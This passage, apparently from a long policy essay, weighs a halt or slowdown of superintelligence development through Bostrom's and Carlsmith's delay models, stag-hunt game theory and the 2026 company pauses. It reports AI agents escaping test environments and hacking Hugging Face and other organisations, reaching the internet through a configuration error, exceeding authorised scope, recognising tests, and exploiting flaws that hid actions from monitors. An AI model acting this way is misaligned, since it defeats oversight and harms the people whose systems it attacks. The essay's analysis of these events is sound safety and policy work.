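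Alexander also argues against waiting too long because safe AI might help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Over the next five years, he considers these dangers minor compared with unsafe AI, but they add up over several decades.

The authors are not firmly opposed to a shutdown (Plan S), and one called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A." The choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether more capable AI would help with safety. Someone who expected a treaty to hold for fifty years and thought expert-level AIs would sabotage alignment research should prefer the shutdown.

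One commenter suggested making a collapse of the deal less dangerous by destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. Countries that left the deal would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and they could use that time to negotiate another. An author thought this was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but worried that in a world with few advanced chips, 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much greater advantage. Still, the proposal weakens the main argument against Plan S, which depends on the race resuming quickly.

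### What the time would be for

Plan A makes sense only if the best use of the time is research on real AI systems, with AI doing more and more of it. Some critics would rather improve people first. One commenter argued that we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, it makes sense to wait for smarter people to work on the problem. The commenter imagined raising everyone's intelligence by three standard deviations, which would make the average person about as intelligent as the top one in 700 people today.

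Another commenter, who works on ways to enhance adult intelligence, thought this would need big breakthroughs, but said genetic engineering of embryos could work within a couple of decades. The children would then need time to grow up. A Plan A author estimated that raising the whole population's intelligence that much would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved extremely quickly. The author also doubted that smarter people would be more cautious, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence are very intelligent. Reliable lie detectors and better public debate might help as much, as might a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe.

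Other critics hope for progress in theory or politics. One trusts a few researchers outside the big companies who study alignment with almost no computing power, and would like the world to have fewer chips, since the companies need them and these researchers don't. Another hopes that within a century the United States and China could be as friendly as France and Germany are today, and that the world might then resume AI development without a race.

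These disagreements largely determine how long a stop should be. Human enhancement and political change would take decades but wouldn't require better AI. Research by expert-level AIs might take only a few years, but it requires building those AIs first.

AIs that do alignment research might also be worst at the parts that people find hardest to check. Engineers can test whether a program works by running it, but they can't use such a test to decide what an AI should do when its users want incompatible things. When a commenter asked how the AIs in the scenario become good at philosophy, one author agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

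### Living with expert-level AI for years

During the pause the AIs would stop getting smarter, but they would keep working. At a hundred times human speed, a single system could do 500 years of thinking in five years. In the default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after expert-level AI. If someone stole an expert-level model and had enough chips, the other countries might have very little time to react.

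One commenter doubted that people could live with millions of such AIs for ten years and still have a choice about handing over power. The commenter thought control would work only on models older than those that reason step by step before answering. Some evidence already supports this worry. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure, but nobody has tried to contain an expert-level AI in one.

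An author replied that if control did not work at expert level, governments should pause at a lower level where it did. If alignment took longer than a couple of years, the pause could be longer. This is reasonable, but governments would have to discover that control was inadequate before an AI took advantage of it. They would also have to accept slower alignment research, since weaker AIs would be doing it. The economic sacrifice might be easier to accept. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at today's level, its effects over 20 years would be as large as the internet's.

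Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if the world follows Plan A, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone." Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, so Plan A is too dangerous by their standard. Kokotajlo defends it because he considers every alternative worse. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions. Plan A would be a great improvement on that, but anyone who believes governments could sustain a long halt has little reason to accept a 15 per cent risk.

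### Whether governments would agree to it

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. One commenter said that even an international pause within two years would take a political miracle. Plan A would also require the United States to give up its lead and let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and Trump's rejection of global regulation rules that out for now.

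China might refuse too. Another commenter pointed out that the deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Someone replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if they lost the race, because an American superintelligence might remove them from power or even kill them.

Kokotajlo thinks rivals can cooperate closely without trusting each other. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union planned the war against Germany together while Soviet spies were stealing American atomic secrets. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, adjusting the deal as AI changes. But American and Chinese leaders don't agree about AI as fully as the wartime allies agreed on who the enemy was.

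The proposal is meant for a time when that changes. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the people who have a plausible plan ready shape what follows. If another alarming model or a serious accident persuaded leaders to act, they would need something more detailed than a demand to stop.

Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He believes Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. The US government could start, for instance, by requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development.

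## The case against a long halt

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both prevent superintelligence for a decade or more. Opponents of such a long wait argue that people would die who could have been saved by superintelligence, and that democracies might lose their lead in AI to authoritarian states. Others see no reason to wait because they think superintelligence poses little danger.

### Why waiting costs lives

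The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped make the dangers of superintelligence a public concern, has since worked out what people would lose by waiting for it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. One could equally maintain, he writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." Kokotajlo and others compare AI development to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to surgery on someone with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it.

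Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of healthy people that age die each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

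The threshold is this high because 1,400 years is such a large gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. Most advocates of a halt don't want to forgo superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait.

In this second model, everyone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of waiting, while each year of safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk from AI. Waiting another year helps as long as the research lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the expected loss of life from the delay. That loss is roughly 2.5 per cent multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well, since only a successful launch would have saved anyone.

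Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, while the loss from the delay is equivalent to only about 1.25 points, so waiting is well worth it. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Another year would remove just under 2 points, but the loss from the delay would be about as large as that gain, so there is no longer any reason to wait.

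The best wait for other starting points, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is as follows.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
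| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Under Bostrom's method, waiting several decades makes sense only if the starting risk is extreme and research is slow. At 99 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress a year, the best wait is 35 years. It is 97 years for people who discount the future by 3 per cent a year, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is extreme and expect alignment to take a very long time. Someone with their beliefs could accept Bostrom's whole method and still want the halt that MIRI proposes.

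Anyone who followed the model would also accept a lot of risk at launch. In one version Bostrom tries, people discount the future, expect a better quality of life and dislike gambling with the years they already have. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, they would still launch when it had fallen to about 21 per cent, twice the level at which Scher and colleagues would call a halt.

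Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and pausing just before its full release, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He does not sharply distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally arrive in five years. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, people do best when developers build it as soon as possible and then hold it back for 1.3 years.

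This is the opposite of what MIRI wants, and it depends on researchers being able to study a finished AGI without losing control of it. The scenario's rates of progress are also assumptions. Bostrom himself puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require rivals to stop too.

He does not think anyone should fix the launch date in advance. If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, developers should launch early if it passes repeatedly and wait longer if it fails. In the same five-year scenario, but with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. Real tests may be less useful if models recognise them, as GPT-6 Astra often does.

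The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for safer AI, but an 80-year-old with cancer probably doesn't. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should hurry more. But a treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. If people expected such a treatment within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI.

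### How much risk a year's delay must remove

Carlsmith uses a simpler calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For instance, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would save 160 million people on average, while 60 million would die during the delay. Cutting it only to 19.5 per cent would save 40 million, so it would be better not to wait.

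This slightly overstates the number of deaths that waiting would cause. With a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now would save only 48 million of those 60 million people on average.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high, though he has not fully worked out why it differs from the current rate of 0.75 per cent. Much of the gap comes from age, since half of the world's people are younger than about 30 and few of them will die this year. The death rate among people alive today would climb as they grew older, so the current rate is the better guide to a delay of a few years, but Bostrom's average becomes more realistic over several decades. If the rate stayed at 0.75 per cent, the 9.4-year wait in Bostrom's model would become about 20 years.

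Carlsmith's larger objection is that these sums count only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, whereas the deaths during a delay, though terrible, would not. For someone who cares about those generations, the main danger of waiting is that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 per cent.

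A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks early safety research could easily do that, and could probably meet the higher threshold of 0.75 points too. He concludes that an ideal, well-coordinated world would wait at least several years. It would perhaps not wait decades, because researchers would solve the easier problems first and later years would bring smaller gains.

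The case for a halt can depend on whether future people count. Suppose a ten-year halt would lower the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, or half a point a year. On average, it would save 400 million people alive today, but about 600 million would die during the wait. Anyone who counts only people now alive should therefore reject this halt. Giving full weight to future generations reverses that conclusion, because the yearly reduction of half a point is five times the yearly background risk.

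That second answer depends on the background risk staying low. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total danger only if AI is dangerous compared with everything else that could destroy humanity. If current AI models helped more people to make biological weapons, and the background risk rose to 1 per cent a year, the ten-year halt in the example would do more harm than good. Carlsmith accepts this possibility, but he expects some dangers to remain for years after someone builds a safe superintelligence. If they do, a delay would do less harm than the simple calculation implies.

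The same reasoning counts against waiting until superintelligence is almost certainly safe. Binder's economist-style model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would lift a halt only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. Further waiting makes extinction more likely once another year of research removes less risk than humanity faces during that year.

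Some critics reject Bostrom's approach altogether. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most people, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Carlsmith points out that if Bostrom had described people's interests correctly, people would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. Most people don't live that way, and Carlsmith doubts they are mistaken.

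Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### How a pause could go wrong

Even a pause of the right length might do harm if governments handled it badly. Bostrom worries that a pause could come too early, and that people who found it pointless would then refuse to support another when it was needed. An exemption for national security might push AI research into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. And if campaigners called for a pause, failed to get one and no catastrophe followed, people might stop listening to warnings about AI. He also lists a compute overhang and the concentration of power as dangers.

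Bostrom also fears that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. This is most likely under a strictly enforced global ban, because no country could continue the work and show that it was safe. Under a looser ban, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Bostrom thinks it would be less hazardous for a leading developer to pause until it had used up its lead, because such a pause would end by itself.

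MIRI's draft has no end date, so it could become permanent. Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and the repeated checks he proposes would give developers a way to resume. Still, governments can reverse a ban that lasts too long, but not an extinction.

### Losing the lead

Opponents have made the strategic argument since the first campaign for a pause. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, technology experts warned a Senate subcommittee that stopping would let China develop AI that suited its own political system and perhaps set the global standard, as Fox News reported. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, and that the United States could do more to reduce the risks by staying at the forefront of the technology.

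One objection to a long halt is that whoever has the best AI could gain lasting military and economic dominance. The United States would soon lose its lead if it stopped alone, but it might also lose its lead under an agreement with China. China could use the time to catch up, and inspectors who judged whether an American model was safe might have to learn how its developers built it. A permanent dictatorship supported by AI would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss this objection.

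A halt is most dangerous when one side stops and the other doesn't. Under a joint halt, governments could try to freeze both countries roughly where they are, so the lead would matter less. Beating China to superintelligence would also be little comfort if nobody could control it. Carlsmith says that people who admit the danger of losing control but refuse any serious restraint are in effect saying "then our plan is to die" about the cases where survival depends on restraint.

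Americans may also have misjudged China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It cites evidence that the race story misrepresents China's priorities and has damaged international cooperation. Even if that is right, Chinese companies are close behind American ones, and China's government could change its priorities during a long halt.

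### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US administration has adopted the strategic argument in its simplest form. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins." He said "negative forces" were raising problems that would never happen, but accepted that the authorities could put guardrails on AI, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). In a later post he said that existing criminal and regulatory powers were enough and that further guardrails could endanger the lead. Vance was milder, saying the risks deserved consideration, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*.

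On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He also ruled out combining American and Chinese efforts, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Trump believes that the United States is ahead "by a lot." If he is right, it could slow down for a while to do safety research without falling behind. If the lead is as short as Amodei thinks, a long American halt would require China to stop too, through the kind of cooperation that Trump rejected.

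Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that some of Trump's allies call the industry's warnings overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest may fit some executives, but it is harder to make against Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic.

China has not offered to slow down either. After Amodei's essay, its foreign ministry criticised calls to curb AI out of fear and urged countries to develop the technology openly and inclusively. It warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI, NDTV Profit reports. China's position leaves more room for common rules than Trump's does. But a government can support international rules and still want its companies to build more capable AI, so the statement is weak evidence that China would accept a halt.

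### Whether governments can still stop

Some critics believe the chance for a long halt has already passed. Muhammad Amir, who studies international security at Deakin University, takes the danger seriously. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he addresses the more careful proposals, in which the few actors at the frontier would slow down once AI crossed agreed thresholds. He argues that even these would require too much of governments, because each would have to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

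Amir cites American restrictions on chip sales to China. Within a year, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for a Huawei phone, which the restrictions should have prevented. He also describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic pointed out that the vulnerability that prompted the order could already be reproduced in rival systems.

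These cases don't show that a joint halt is impossible. The United States imposed the chip restrictions on China, which had a strong incentive to get around them. An agreement that both governments wanted would be easier to keep, though not easy. The June order shows that suspending one company's models achieves little while its rivals carry on, but also that a government can make an AI company withdraw a product. Brookings argued in 2023 that no American agency had clear authority to order a moratorium on training and that companies might claim a constitutional right to train on data they had lawfully collected. Congress could provide the authority, but a law granting it would still face a challenge in court.

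Amir would concentrate on limits that each country has reason to keep whatever its rivals do. A human should authorise every use of lethal force, and the major powers should have a direct line for when an automated system raises an alarm. These measures could prevent an accidental war and would require much less trust than a halt. But they would not stop a company from training a superintelligence that it couldn't control, so they can't replace a halt for someone who fears that outcome.

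Garekar thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Carlsmith is more hopeful that politics could change as AI affects people's lives more directly. He points out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War, which would have seemed impossible in quieter times. He also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will cheat has less reason to keep its own promises. If governments wait for an incident, the first one large enough to change their minds might also be too large to recover from.

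### If the danger is overstated

Other opponents deny that there is much to fear. *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called instead for a pause in "dystopian AI thinking." *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a more detailed attack on Bostrom's earlier work, breaks his argument into separate claims. According to the paper, the danger requires both that an AI improve itself very rapidly and that nobody can predict its goals. If AI improved slowly, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. The paper also criticizes Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a measurable way.

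*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that humanity is in danger, but from biotechnology. Specialised software far short of superintelligence could help one determined person build a devastating biological weapon, so worrying about superintelligence might distract from a more urgent threat. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would do little to reduce that threat, because it would leave existing models and many specialised ones in use.

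Both papers predate today's AI models. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that developers can lose control of AI for a while, but it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone, or that anyone will build one soon.

If the sceptics are right, a long halt is a bad idea. If the whole risk from superintelligence is 0.5 per cent, no delay can lower it by 0.75 points, so waiting even a year would lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. People would also lose better medicines and other benefits, and investors would lose money, in return for very little safety. A short delay could still meet Carlsmith's lower bar, but only if a year of research removed more than a fifth of the risk.

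People who think superintelligence is impossible, or at least very distant, can't consistently use every argument against a halt. Bostrom's estimate of an enormous loss from delay assumes that superintelligence would soon let people live for centuries. If nobody can build it, a halt would deprive people only of what more modest AI would have achieved.

Most people cannot be sure whether the sceptics who consider superintelligence safe are right. A government that would otherwise put the risk at 20 per cent, but gives the sceptics an even chance of being right, should lower its estimate to 10 per cent. If research could remove a tenth of that in the first year, the risk would fall by one percentage point, which is still enough to justify waiting that year.

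## Whether restraint can be voluntary

At Davos, Hassabis offered to support a pause if everyone else joined, and other industry leaders have since made similar conditional promises. Such promises could lead to a long stop without enforcement only if each developer has reason to keep its word as long as the others keep theirs.

### Why rivals might wait without being forced to

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by cheating no matter what the other does, so both cheat. If AI development works like this, rivals will stop only when something outside the game changes their incentives.

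Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is a better meal than a hare, so a hunter should go for the stag if he expects his partner to help, and for the hare if he doesn't. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, he gains nothing by abandoning a partner who cooperates.

In Carlsmith's example, your country and a rival each decide whether to rush to build superintelligence. You think the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if only you rush, 60 per cent if only your rival does and 10 per cent if neither does. To compare the choices, you also need to value the world if people survive. For illustration, suppose it is worth 1 if you lead it, 0.8 if both countries share power and 0.5 if your rival leads, while extinction is worth 0. Multiplying each value by the chance of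 survival gives your expected result in each case.

| Your choice | If your rival waits | If your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.35 |

The 0.35 assumes that you have an even chance of winning the race, so it is the average of 0.50 and 0.20.

Each country does best by doing whatever its rival does. If its rival sees the game the same way, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which neither does, and both countries prefer the first. A country that went ahead while the other waited would gain the lead but raise its own risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent.

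You have to choose without knowing what your rival will do. With these numbers, waiting is the better bet if you think your rival is at least 41 per cent likely to wait. That is a modest requirement for two governments. But if a company has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the result, each would need to be about 80 per cent likely to wait.

A country should sometimes wait even if its rival rushes because, as Carlsmith points out, a second project may add a danger of its own. Suppose both countries finish their systems, and each system might kill everyone whether or not the other does. The chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If the surviving world were worth 0.75 on average, rushing would yield 0.15, which is less than the 0.20 from staying out. This calculation assumes that the first superintelligence would not prevent the second,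 and that the two projects would not fail for the same reasons. Both assumptions are doubtful, since developers use similar methods.

### When one side doubts the danger

Suppose your rival thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe. It expects a payoff of 1 from rushing while you wait and only 0.8 from waiting with you. If you rush, it expects 0.75 from rushing too and 0.5 from waiting. It will therefore rush whatever you do, and your best reply is to rush too, even though you think the race risks extinction and expect a payoff of only 0.35 from it.

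Your rival might also refuse an enforceable agreement. With an even chance of winning, it would slightly prefer sharing power to racing, but it would prefer to race if it thought its chance was above 60 per cent. Trump, who dismisses many of the warnings and believes that the United States is ahead "by a lot", seems close to this position.

A player could also take the danger seriously and still rush. With the same values, overtaking a rival who waits makes sense for anyone who puts the risk of doing so below 28 per cent, even if joint waiting would cut the risk to 10 per cent. Amodei's own estimate of the risk of catastrophe, 10 to 25 per cent, is below that threshold. If leaders minded sharing power less, and valued the shared world at 0.95 instead of 0.8, the threshold would fall to 14.5 per cent, so a smaller perceived risk would be enough to hold them back.

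Companies also have commercial reasons to rush. Rodriguez explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals may release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez also expects pauses to set companies back further over time. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, a company that stopped for a month might fall several months behind. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

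### How the companies restrained themselves in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the logic of the stag hunt, since a company that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to stop alone, but it also means that Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing when the race is closest.

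In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

That summer both companies did pause some of their work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked four other services in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's safety rules class as critical.

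OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company used the time to isolate its test environments from the internet and to monitor far more of its models' activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious security alert within 30 minutes, they are now expected to pause the activity that set it off.

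OpenAI reports that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later. Rodriguez says that outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe.

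On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed on 1 October.

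Nobody outside the company had to approve that decision. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

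During the September pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision applied to a product, and a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for research, so shelving a release does not necessarily slow work on the model's successor.

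Anthropic's first pause followed accidents during cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models running without their usual safeguards broke into the systems of real organisations. The company halted external tests of this kind and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

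Unlike the first delay, the company's second, which Amodei announced on 30 November, was not prompted by an accident. Amodei insists on this point in a passage quoted in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if this work is unfinished in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work and that more than 100 others will follow, while smaller research projects continue.

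*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical news roundup from Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a delay that long would halve its lead. The roundup also reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show what a company risks when it waits and its competitors don't, though they don't prove that Google was careless.

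### From separate pauses to a common pace

The companies mostly paused after accidents of their own. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have had them respond together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and any developer whose model failed would pause and notify the others. The others would then pause related work too, until everyone had suitable safeguards. In the simplest version, only public pressure would hold companies to this.

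Amodei proposed a slower shared pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He has since come to support slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

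Amodei would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees. They could report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step would be to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. One likely obstacle is competition law, since rivals who agree to delay better products can look like a cartel.

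Altman replied that he agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, customers would see slower progress while companies kept building more capable models in private.

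On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. These measures may help outsiders notice a broken promise, but a company could adopt all of them without slowing its AI development.

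Amodei argues that voluntary measures will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top." When people choose Anthropic over other employers because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise on evaluators suggests that firms do copy each other. But Amodei admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field. Unlike an evaluation programme, which a company can copy while racing as fast as before, a long halt would require it to leave the race.

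Even the evaluators may have less access than the companies promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, praises the commitment but says the companies are not providing full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This matters because, as in the stag hunt, a company that wants to wait with its rivals needs some way of knowing that they are waiting.

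Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. That pause would remove Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build AI first, but he might still refuse it because he hopes for AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely. In that case, other developers' agreement to stop would not be enough to make him stop. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but he hasn't said what evidence would persuade him.

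Other critics object to leaving the choice with executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and concludes that regulation has to change those incentives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than improvised decisions. Amodei himself wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successor. Representative Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, replied to Amodei's November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

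### Why a pause of weeks is not a halt of years

The pauses of 2026 are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety, but much weaker evidence that they would forgo development for a decade. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and Anthropic's current delay is six weeks. A ten-year halt would be more than 80 times as long as Anthropic's delay and 40 times as long as a three-month lead.

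The companies also knew fairly clearly what to do. Engineers could close a route to the internet, extend monitoring to more models and then try to break the new defences. Nobody has such a list of repairs for alignment, so a company that stopped until researchers had solved it would have to explain to its investors every year why it still could not say when it would resume.

The companies also kept running smaller experiments, which let them recover some of the lost time. Under a real halt they would have to give up those experiments too, and their best researchers might leave for a rival that had not stopped.

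### How much time partial restraint would buy

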